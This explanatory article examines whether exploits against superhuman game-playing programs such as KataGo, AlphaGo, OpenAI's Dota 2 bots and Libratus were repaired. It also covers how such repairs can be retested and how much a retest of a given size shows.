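# Whether exploits found in superhuman game-playing programs were ever fixed

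## Exploits, repairs and retests

An exploit against a game-playing program is a way of playing that reliably beats the program by making it blunder, but that would fail against a competent human. Programs now play chess, Go, poker and some video games better than almost anyone, yet people, and other programs built for attack, have found exploits against several of them. These defeats are better known than what happened afterwards. Some developers changed the program, and the result may or may not have been checked, while others moved on to new work. An exploit takes advantage of a blind spot, a class of positions or situations that the program misjudges. A repair is any change meant to remove a blind spot, and a retest is play against the repaired program to check whether the change worked.

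### The programs

OpenAI's bots for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five attack each other's bases, played in public from 2017 to 2019. Outsiders cannot run them, and OpenAI retired the last of them, OpenAI Five, after its public games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo, which played Go matches between 2015 and 2017, and AlphaStar, which played matches of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2018 and 2019. It released neither of the programs that played those matches. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in January 2017. They also kept it private.

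The rest are open-source projects that anyone can download and run. Volunteers have developed the chess engine Stockfish since 2008 and its rival Leela Chess Zero since 2018. The Go program KataGo dates from 2019, when its creator described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Its trained networks are also free to download.

### Self-play and search

In self-play training, a program learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. KataGo and Leela Chess Zero follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. DeepMind used the same design to train networks for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), although a network trained for chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

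Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, set out the procedure step by step. A neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move (the prior) and an estimate of the game's outcome (the value). The program then searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and on each trip down the tree it follows the move with the highest total of

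Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far beyond that move, P is the move's prior, N counts the trips through the current position, n counts those that took this move, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that look good and moves that the search has so far neglected, but a move with a tiny prior gets little attention however good it really is. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its priors come closer to the choices the search made and its values closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next round of games.

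A Go program's visits are the positions it examines before each move, and its strength rises steeply with their number. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits, the paper estimated, it was more than 600 points above the top-ranked human on the Elo scale, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict the score between them. A report that an exploit beats KataGo, or has stopped beating it, is therefore hard to interpret without the number of visits.

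OpenAI Five did no tree search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that picks an action directly on every fourth frame of the game, from between 8,000 and 80,000 possibilities. Libratus relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, which goes through the game repeatedly and shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more.

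### Why self-play misses some situations

Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked had learned from about 57 million self-play games, so it had seen only a tiny fraction of them and had to generalise. This matters more because self-play games don't sample positions evenly. Trudeau and Bowling explain that AlphaZero starts every training game from the initial position and chooses moves with deliberate randomness only for the first few turns. After that, it plays the move that got the most visits in its search. Some random noise in the priors remains, but unusual positions deep in the game stay rare.

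A second difficulty is that the opponent in self-play has the same blind spots. If a network wrongly takes some formation to be safe, neither side has a reason to attack it, and the game's result never corrects the mistake. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) cautiously suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration in this way. Self-play finds and corrects most easy exploits during training, so the exploits that remain tend to involve positions it rarely reaches. One example is the cyclic attack on Go programs, in which the victim's stones form a ring and the program fails to detect that they are in danger until they are captured.

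OpenAI's Dota 2 agents learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that waits in a fixed place on the map, even though killing it is worth a lot to a strong team. The agents always lost to Roshan early in training, and Berner and colleagues report that by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. OpenAI then varied Roshan's health at random, down to zero, so that some agents would happen to find it easy to kill. The agents also played 20% of their training games against older versions, since an agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to handle strategies that version no longer uses.

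Self-play is not guaranteed to close these gaps, though there are theoretical reasons to expect that it would, given time. Some theorists have argued that in games like Go, results become more consistent as skill rises, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. Idealised forms of self-play also provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof does not cover a finite training run with a network that approximates. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training a nearly converged network for 9×9 Go. Ordinary AlphaZero training brought no improvement, but when they restarted games from the positions that the network had misjudged worst, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. This is some evidence that a finished run can leave correctable errors that ordinary self-play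 no longer reaches. However, win rate against KataGo measures general strength, and the experiment did not test whether an attacker could exploit the network.

### Exploits and ordinary losses

A strong program can also lose because its opponent is better. OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 championship, in August 2018, and OpenAI attributed the losses to the bot still being weaker than the best humans. Such a loss is a reason to train the program more, but it isn't evidence of a particular blind spot.

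To separate the two cases, Wang and colleagues looked for results that form a circle, which no ranking of players by skill could explain. They trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent (the victim). Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead on points. KataGo without search is roughly as strong as a weak professional, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. The researchers also tracked computing use, to rule out the trivial "attack" of training a better Go player for longer than the victim. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

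Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional features that imitate human habits, and KataGo lost under the scoring rules it was trained and configured to use. This is evidence against the suspicion some people had that KataGo passed only because it had learned the human courtesy of stopping when a game is plainly decided.

Tseng and colleagues later turned the human comparison into a definition. A program is not "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better by taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer. Because the observer chooses the moments, the person does not have to notice in advance that something is about to go wrong. For the exploits in their study, an amateur who took over at the right moment could avert the loss virtually every time.

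### Three kinds of repair

The most direct repair is a hand-written rule. To counter the passing trick, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a new match. Such rules are quick to write and easy to inspect, but someone has to know the blind spot first, and a rule may do harm elsewhere. This one created a weakness in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The repaired program could not pass, and another adversary learned to steer it into that position.

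A developer can instead add training data without changing the method. Wu did this for some notoriously complicated Go openings by adding a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. A related technique starts some self-play games from chosen board positions, called seeded positions, so that the program plays rare situations often enough to learn them. This also requires a person to know what to collect, though the network may generalise from the examples to cases that nobody wrote down.

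The last option is to change the training method so that it exposes blind spots nobody has identified in advance. The restarts used by Tsai and colleagues are one example, because the restart positions are chosen based on the program's own errors. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a similar system, which begins half its games from archived positions and favours those where search had substantially corrected the network's estimate. AlphaStar's league training, in which some agents train only to find weaknesses in the others, changes the opponents instead of the starting positions. Changing the network architecture also fits best in this category. All these changes usually require a long new training run, and it is hard to tell afterwards which blind spots they removed.

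### Fixed and adaptive retests

A fixed retest runs the old exploit, unchanged, against the repaired program, while an adaptive retest lets an attacker search for a new exploit against it. The two can give very different results. Tseng and colleagues took an adversary that never won against a repaired KataGo network and trained it further against that network. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variation on the original strategy. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with attacking.

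The evidence for a repair therefore comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. No repair reported. The developers may have made one quietly, but they published nothing.
2. Repair reported, no retest published.
3. The repair passed a fixed retest.
4. The repair passed an adaptive retest.

A repair that passes a fixed retest and then fails an adaptive one stays at the third grade, but how it fails is worth recording. In the case above, the attacker used a variant of the old exploit, so the repair had covered only part of the blind spot. Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on a version of KataGo that could no longer pass early. The new adversary won by the cyclic attack, and they checked that none of its wins used the passing trick, so that repair had held but the program had another blind spot.

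Even the fourth grade depends on the attacker's effort, because a failed search shows only that this attacker, with this much computing, found nothing. The fourth grade also requires access to the program. The adversaries in both Go studies trained by querying the victim's network on positions they chose, which outsiders can do with KataGo but not with OpenAI Five or AlphaStar.

A stronger successor does not count as a retest of any grade. After OpenAI Five's last public games, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, and Berner and colleagues report that it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Both agents had learned through much the same self-play, so games between them would be least likely to expose a shared blind spot. In KataGo, a weakness did persist in a later network. By December 2022, KataGo's training run had produced a larger network than the one Wang and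 colleagues first attacked, and they thought such networks might be up to 150 Elo stronger. The larger network had not been repaired, and at 200 visits it lost all 50 games to the old adversary.

### How many games a retest needs

Suppose the repaired program still loses to the old exploit with probability p in each game. The chance that it gets through n games without a loss is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

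p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 games without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the program's loss rate is about 14%. A program that still loses to the exploit in one game out of seven could still produce that record. About 300 games without a loss would lower the bound to 1%, and the 1,000 games of the passing retest lower it to 0.3%.

Published figures can differ slightly because many authors use a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. Wang and colleagues use one for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They note that this record shows only that its win rate is at least 83%, or that its loss rate is at most 17%. Either calculation assumes that the games are independent, so 20 repetitions of the same sequence of moves would count as one game.

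The number of games needed also depends on how well the exploit worked before the repair. If it used to win 97% of the time, a few games without a loss are strong evidence that something has changed, though not that the blind spot is gone. Repairs are harder to judge when the exploit was weak. The cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. At that rate, ELF OpenGo would get through a 20-game retest without a loss about half the time even if nobody had repaired it.

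## Repairs made between matches

Developers in the middle of a contest don't have time for a retest of several hundred games. In 2016 and 2017, three teams repaired their programs during a contest or in the months after it, and each described its own repair. Such accounts are often the only evidence of what a team changed and how quickly. They are weaker evidence that the change worked, because the next opponent was trying to win and had no particular reason to try the old exploit.

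### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 and took it to The International in August 2017. Each player controls one hero, and the two heroes fight over a single lane, along which both sides' computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards each other. A player wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying the tower that guards the enemy's end of the lane. Players also buy items for their heroes, and they call the choice and order of purchases a build.

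According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the team chose the bot's builds, approving a few dozen for training and picking one of them for matches. Both sides in self-play used this list, so a build missing from it never appeared in training. Self-play usually misses situations because they are rare, but here the developers had excluded some by hand, presumably without meaning to.

On Monday 7 August, a professional known as Pajkatt found an exploit in OpenAI's bot. He lost two games to it and won the third by buying an early magic wand, an item that stores a charge when an enemy casts a spell nearby and later turns the charges into health. He baited the bot into a fight and then used the wand to heal himself. OpenAI writes that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had never played against someone with an early wand.

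The team added Pajkatt's build to the training list and carried on with self-play. The bot's results that week were as follows.

| Date | Opponent | Bot's version | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 7 August | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 7 August | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 7 August | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 9 August | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 10 August | 6–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 9 August | 1–2 |
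| 11 August | Dendi | 11 August | 2–0 |

The later wins are poor evidence that the wand repair worked, because OpenAI does not report whether Arteezy, Sumail or Dendi bought one early, and other changes to the bot could have contributed. On Wednesday afternoon the newest version was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps, because it had learned to bait other bots into attacking it. The team combined it with Monday's bot, which played only the first wave, and finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. More self-play later removed the problem, as the bot learned to counter the bait. Before Sumail's games the team also updated the separately trained routine for blocking creeps at the start, and trained the main bot further.

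The bot's 10–0 result against Arteezy puts the 95% upper bound on its loss rate at about 26%, but only for opponents who play as Arteezy did. A day later, in Sumail's second set of games, Sumail won two out of three against the 9 August version. OpenAI's first announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), published on 11 August, did not mention these losses and described the bot as undefeated that week against Sumail and Arteezy, which in Sumail's case was true only of the newest version.

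Sumail noticed that the bot cast its razes, a damaging spell, from where he could not see it, which is indirect evidence that training had taught it something about wands. A spell cast out of the enemy's sight adds no charge to the enemy's wand, which OpenAI had not known. The bot had probably picked up this habit in games against opponents who carried wands, although the original list may have included builds with a wand bought later. The habit does not show how often Pajkatt's plan would still have worked. This repair stays at the second grade on the scale of evidence, a reported repair without a published retest.

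### Three exploits from a public event

OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot, and they played over 1,000 games in which they could try to beat it by any means. Three kinds of exploit succeeded:

- In creep pulling, the player goes behind the bot's outer towers, attracts its creeps as they appear and leads them around the map. Dozens of creeps end up chasing the player, and eventually the bot's tower falls by attrition.
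- Two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, make the player much faster than the bot at level 1. This allows a quick first kill, and the player then has to use the head start to get a second.
- A player can kill the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time.

The level 1 kill is the least convincing example of an exploit. OpenAI notes that it takes a lot of skill, and the players who managed it were rated 6,000 to 7,000, while 58% of players are rated below 3,000. A human opponent might well have died the same way. Creep pulling fits the definition better, since a competent human would presumably stop defending an empty lane and respond. One player also tried to distract the bot by rushing at it with couriers, the animals that carry items to a hero, but this failed.

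OpenAI wrote that fixing these faults for the one-on-one game would be similar to fixing the one Pajkatt had found. That is plausible for the orb of venom and wind lace, a build the team could add to its list. It is less obvious for creep pulling, which needs no special item. For the bot to learn a defence, an opponent would have to pull creeps in its training games, and a list of builds can't ensure that.

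OpenAI did not report making any of these repairs in the post. It explained that it was focusing on the five-player game, where it did not consider such tricks exploits because the program would have to handle strange situations routinely. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever repaired the one-on-one bot. Ten months later, OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, a separate system for the five-player game.

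### AlphaGo after game four

Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost the first three games of his five-game match against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, but won the fourth on 13 March. With his 78th move, he wedged a stone into the centre of the board, and AlphaGo answered badly and eventually resigned. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the mistake came at move 79 but AlphaGo registered it only around move 87. In tweets reproduced in *Human outsmarts AI* (2016), he explained that he meant the output of the value network, which put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87.

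In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, the forum user Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee's move at less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude guessed that this figure was the move's prior. If so, the search would have explored the move very little, if at all, because AlphaGo chose which moves to explore by a formula much like the one given earlier for AlphaZero. After 10,000 trips through a position, the formula's bonus for an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 is no larger than its bonus for a move with a prior of 30% already tried about 3,000 times. The low prior would explain why AlphaGo did not foresee the wedge, but not why it still answered wrongly once the stone was on the board.

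Right after the game, DeepMind described the problem only in general terms. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told reporters that because the program learned from self-play, it was hard to say where the gaps in its knowledge would be. In his statement, published by the Korean news site beSUCCESS, he added that internal evaluations alone were a poor way to find them. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Hassabis said the loss would help the team identify weaknesses it needed to address.

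AlphaGo beat Lee two days later in game five, the last of the match. According to Google's match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a commentator saw a similar-looking mistake at move 48. It is unclear whether DeepMind changed anything between the two games, so game five isn't evidence for or against a repair.

The first specific statement came fifteen weeks after the loss. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, gave a lecture in Leiden on 29 June 2016. Universiteit Leiden's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) confirms that the lecture took place and that the organisers recorded it, but does not mention a repair. The detail comes from a discussion on a Go forum. It began with a post by wineandgolover, in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, who had not attended, and another member then summarised the recording. According to this summary, Huang's slide on game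 four offered two possible causes, both with question marks:

1. The horizon effect, which means that the correct answer lay too deep in the tree for the search to reach.
2. A weakness of the value network, because the training set contained too few similar positions.

According to the slide, the problem was fixed in the latest version. Huang also said that the current AlphaGo played correctly after Lee's 78th move. The member who summarised the talk had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more.

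DeepMind reported retesting a later version on the same position, although the report is second-hand. The retest covered only that position, and the summary does not give the move AlphaGo chose this time, how long it searched or how often the team repeated the trial. One correct move also does not show whether AlphaGo would have handled similar positions, which matters because Huang's second explanation concerned a whole class of them. If the training set had too few such positions, more training might have improved AlphaGo's play across the class or only in the well-known example. Someone in the audience asked how many more weaknesses like this one the network had, but the summary does not record an answer.

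In May 2017, before AlphaGo played the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, Hassabis said that the team had worked hard to close the knowledge gaps Lee had exposed. He was confident that AlphaGo had improved in those situations, but said DeepMind would not know for sure until it had played someone like Ke. AlphaGo won all three games. Nothing suggests that Ke steered every game into the kind of position Lee had reached, and even if he had, three wins would leave an upper bound of 63% on AlphaGo's loss rate in such positions.

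A later program, KataGo, offers some evidence on whether Lee won because AlphaGo blundered. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a page by AI Sensei, a company that offers computer reviews of Go games, reports that its KataGo engine would keep a comfortable lead in game four after Lee's move 78. If that is right, AlphaGo lost a game it should have won. But Michael Redmond, a professional commentator, called the move brilliant, and a strong human might also have missed the reply. Lee won this way once and had no chance to show he could repeat it reliably, so the game revealed a blind spot but did not establish an exploit. KataGo's better answer also does not show how AlphaGo would do if retested, because KataGo is a different program with its own training.

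### Libratus's nightly repairs

Libratus had a procedure for repairing itself during the match. It played heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. Players started each hand with $20,000 in chips and could bet almost any amount up to all they had left. This gives the game about 10^161 decision points, far too many to compute an answer for each.

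Libratus started from a stored strategy, computed by solving a simplified game, or abstraction, that allowed only certain bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* calls this strategy the blueprint. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus computed a new response to the opponent's exact bet during play. In the first two rounds, it usually relied on the blueprint and rounded any bet size missing from it to a nearby one. Treating a $101 bet as $100 does little harm, but the best response to $150 is probably quite different from the best response to either $100 or $200. An opponent who notices the error can exploit it by repeatedly betting $150.

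Brown and Sandholm tested how serious the problem can be in a reduced form of poker with three bet sizes, using a program whose abstraction contained only two of them. They measured the program's exploitability, which is how much more it would lose against a worst-case opponent than a perfect strategy would. With the best available rounding method, exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. When the program computed an answer to the missing bet, exploitability fell to 119. The experiment tested the method Libratus used during play, but the overnight repairs had the same purpose. The full blueprint had many more bet sizes in the early rounds, so its rounding errors there were smaller.

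The repairs followed a daily cycle:

1. During the day, Libratus recorded the bet sizes that its opponents used in the first betting round.
2. In the evening, it chose three new sizes to solve, based on how often the opponents had used a size and how far it was from the nearest one in the blueprint.
3. Overnight, a supercomputer worked out a strategy for the play that follows each new bet.
4. In the morning, Libratus added each size whose solution had settled down well enough.
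5. When an opponent next made a bet close to one of the added sizes, Libratus used the new answer.

Three was simply the number of gaps that the available computers could usually fill to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. For one of the three, Libratus took the opponents' most common bet size of the day. It found the other two by scoring the gaps between neighbouring sizes in the blueprint. With bets measured as fractions of the pot (the money already at stake), a bet x between stored sizes A and B added

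min(x − A, B − x)

to that gap's score. A bet halfway between two stored sizes therefore counted most, and one almost equal to a stored size counted hardly at all. For each of the two gaps with the highest scores, Libratus added the size

(A + B + 2AB) / (A + B + 2)

Suppose that the blueprint has answers to bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and a professional keeps betting 0.7 of the pot. Each bet adds 0.2 to the score of the gap between those two sizes. If this is one of the two highest-scoring gaps, the new size is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71 of the pot, which is the point at which a standard rounding rule is equally likely to go up or down. The professional's favourite bet now has a close match.

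### Filling gaps without modelling the opponents

Poker programs that learn during a match have typically looked for mistakes in the opponent's play, such as folding too often, and changed their own play to profit from them. This is risky because a program that bluffs more against a cautious player loses money as soon as that player stops being cautious. According to Carnegie Mellon University's own account, Libratus instead used its opponents' bet sizes to look for weaknesses in its own strategy. The opponents' choices determined which calculations Libratus did, but not the results. Libratus also ignored the cards its opponents turned out to hold.

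For the two sizes chosen by gap score, the overnight calculation included a familiar bet size alongside the new one. If the new bet had been the only one included, the imaginary opponent would have made it with every kind of hand, strong or weak. Instead, the opponent could divide its hands between the two bets in whatever way was best, and Libratus had to find an answer that held up against that. Brown and Sandholm therefore describe the fixes as universal, meaning they work against all opponents and not just the ones who prompted them. They derive this from the method and did not test it against new players.

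The calculation for the day's most common bet left out the second size and came closer to opponent modelling. As a safeguard, Libratus used its result only against a player whose last eight bets in the same situation had all been that size. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day, so Libratus rarely used the result. The balanced version mattered more, and by the end of the match it supplied the strategy for roughly half the hands Libratus played.

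### The match against the professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in this form of poker: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The players shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to how well each did. To reduce luck, the organisers paired the players and dealt each one the same cards that Libratus held against the other.

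The rules helped the professionals look for weaknesses in Libratus. Each evening they received the day's hands, including those Libratus had folded, and they could analyse them with any software and outside help they liked. They divided the search, with different players trying different bet sizes. They chose to play on 20 consecutive days, which left Libratus as little time as possible to repair itself.

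Libratus beat the four professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $15 in chips at a $100 big blind. It also beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 if one treats the hands as independent. They cautiously defend that assumption by arguing that both the professionals and Libratus adapted during the match.

The professionals spent almost three weeks searching for new weaknesses in a program that kept changing, which makes this the closest of the three cases to an adaptive retest. But the match tested the whole program, and Libratus might have won by a similar margin without the nightly repairs. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, the blueprint alone was about level, losing by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With the calculations during play, Libratus won by 63 ± 28. Libratus used the nightly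 repairs in half the hands, but Brown and Sandholm published no such comparison to show how much the repairs gained.

Libratus is also the only one of the three with a direct figure for how much computing the repairs took. Filling a few gaps each night for 20 days took about 1.5 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour), compared with about 3 million to build the original blueprint, the whole stored strategy.

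### Why these repairs came quickly

All three faults were narrow enough for the developers to identify what was missing: an item build, a kind of position, and a few bet sizes. The teams were already working on the programs and had computers running and people who understood the training. OpenAI had to add one build to a list, and Libratus's developers had written its repair procedure before the match began.

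Each team also had another opponent to prepare for. OpenAI had two days between Pajkatt and Arteezy, and Libratus had one night between sessions. AlphaGo faced Lee again within two days, but its reported repair came months later, while DeepMind was still developing the program for further matches. An upcoming match gives a team good reason to repair a fault but makes the repair hard to test properly, because the team needs the same days for other improvements.

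A controlled retest would not have been difficult. OpenAI still had Monday's bot and could have played Pajkatt's build against the old and new versions a few hundred times each. DeepMind could have restarted game four from move 78 with both versions of AlphaGo. Each poker professional played two copies of Libratus at once, so one copy could have run without the nightly additions. None of the teams reported running such a test, and no outsider could run one. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Libratus but withheld the program because people play this form of poker for money.

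Developers lost the incentive to fix exploits once their programs had no more opponents to play. OpenAI moved on to the five-player game with three known exploits in the old one still unfixed. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match and moved most of the team to other problems, as Morris (2017) reported in *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players*.

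## OpenAI Five after its public games

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International in August 2018, and OpenAI then trained it for another eight months. OpenAI switched it off after members of the public beat it 42 times in April 2019.

### The faults named in August 2018

OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, a professional team, on 22 August and to a group of leading Chinese players the next day. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI wrote that paiN then won through "various high-level strategic pushes", which points to poor long-term planning but not to any particular blind spot.

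Berner and colleagues describe in more detail how the program played early in training. It forced large group fights and could win in under 20 minutes, but it could not recover once it fell behind, and its losses often took over 45 minutes. Their list of matches against strong teams fits this description.

| Date | Opponent | Wins (minutes) | Losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators' team | 22, 25 | 36 |
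| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | – | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese players | – | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | – |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 28, 26 | – |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 32, 28 | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38, 21 | – |

In August 2018, every game OpenAI Five won took 25 minutes or less, and every game it lost took more than 35. This doesn't prove that it was weak in long games, because a program that wins fights early also finishes early.

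Observers had already named narrower faults at the Benchmark, the public match of 5 August. OpenAI (2018) reported that the humans won the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* described three faults in its play:

- When an opponent blocked its path with Fissure, a spell that raises a temporary wall, a hero stood still and died.
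- Opponents could escape by turning invisible, and the program did little about it.
- It put wards, items that reveal the area around them, in places where they were no use.

PC Gamer added that OpenAI knew about the problems with invisibility and wards and was working on them.

### What changed before the match against OG

Six days before the losses, OpenAI had changed the rules so that the whole team shared one courier that could die, instead of each hero having its own invulnerable one. OpenAI did not think the change explained the defeats. It proposed more training, bug fixes and removing the hand-written scripts that still made some of the program's decisions. In April 2019, the program beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, by two games to none.

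The conditions against OG differed slightly from those in August. A third party had chosen the heroes in August, but against OG the two sides took turns choosing. OpenAI Five could now avoid heroes it played badly, using a table of its estimated chances of winning in all 4.9 million possible match-ups. The game had moved from version 7.19 to 7.21d and the pool had shrunk from 18 heroes to 17, but each team still had a single courier.

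OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute. The program's self-play had increased from about 10,000 years to 45,000, and it beat the August version in 99.9% of games. OpenAI noted that this figure favours the newer program, because both played on a version of Dota 2 that the older one had not trained on. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also wrote that OpenAI had "trained for longer" after critics said the program "can't do strategy".

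OpenAI also edited the network during training, by a method it called surgery. Suppose a layer of the network computes y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W holds the learned weights. To add new inputs, the engineers extended W with zeros:

Ŵ = [W 0]

The new inputs have no effect at first, so the program plays exactly as before. Training then raises their weights if they prove useful. Three days after the second loss, the team doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which increased the whole network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Later edits added timers for the return of Roshan and other neutral monsters, better information about enemy heroes seen some time ago, and two new items. Berner and colleagues don't link any of the edits they list to a fault seen in August. But they leave out minor changes, such as those to scripts, so a targeted bug fix could be missing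 from the list.

One change to the training settings may have helped in long games. Training gives less weight to rewards that are further in the future, at a rate set by a horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each decision. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value. Over the whole run, OpenAI raised H from 60 seconds to 840. At the first setting, a reward ten minutes away counts for almost nothing, and at the second it counts for about half. In a separate experiment, a skilled agent improved when the team continued its training with a longer horizon. But the team changed such settings when progress levelled off, and Berner and colleagues do not present the longer horizon as a response to the August losses.

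OpenAI only partly removed the scripts. In December 2018 the network took over buyback, the decision to pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. Scripts still bought items, chose which abilities to improve, controlled the courier and decided which items a hero kept ready for use. In a Reddit question-and-answer thread that team member nadipity opened in April 2019, the team said it had trained the network to make this last decision about as well as the script did. Training then became unstable in the weeks before the OG match, and the team went back to an earlier version that still used the script.

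### What became of the named faults

The evidence on long games is mixed. OpenAI Five won two games of more than 45 minutes against Team Lithium in October, so it did not always collapse late in games. From January onwards, though, only the first game against OG lasted more than 35 minutes. In a forum thread on that match, the writer gwern asked whether OpenAI had repaired the program's long-term strategy, or whether its early game was now so strong that OG never got far enough to test that strategy. Berner and colleagues write that later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. That would mean training alone repaired the weakness, but they do not report how often the program won from behind.

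OpenAI made one change that could have addressed the problem with wards. The final network had a separate output for choosing where to place a ward, apparently so that more common actions would not overwhelm what it learned about this rare one. It is unclear when OpenAI added this output, and it does not seem to have solved the problem. In the Reddit thread, one developer was "pretty sure" that the program had placed wards much better at the Benchmark than it did in April 2019. When a player asked why it put four wards in the same spot, another developer guessed that it was clearing space for more valuable items.

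Fissure also remained a problem. Berner and colleagues report that the final program put a low value on Earthshaker, the hero who casts it, because their agent had trouble with the spell's geometry. They seem to mean trouble using the spell, and they don't mention whether heroes still got stuck behind it.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG tried to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses with an unusual line-up built for early ambushes, including Riki, a hero who can turn invisible. OG lost, but two games were too few to show that the program had learned to handle invisibility, and public players soon demonstrated that it still couldn't.

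### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI wanted to find out how far people could exploit the program, since it already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot. The day after the OG match, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, gamers' slang for a gimmick, that the program had trouble handling. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had turned learning off, so every team played the same version and could repeat whatever worked.

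Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 and lost 42, to 29 different teams, which gives the published win rate of 99.4%. But the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Counting only completed games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. The fairest figure is probably between the two, because many players left games they were losing, while others left for technical or personal reasons.

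One team won ten games against OpenAI Five. ONE Esports reports that the team avoided group fights and split-pushed (attacked in a lane away from the enemy's main force), while killing the program's creeps before they reached the team's base. The team's heroes used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and they bought items that damage buildings to quickly destroy the Ancient, the building that decides the game, once it was exposed. Fixing these weaknesses would have meant teaching OpenAI Five to defend several lanes at once, deal with invisible enemies and protect its Ancient in time.

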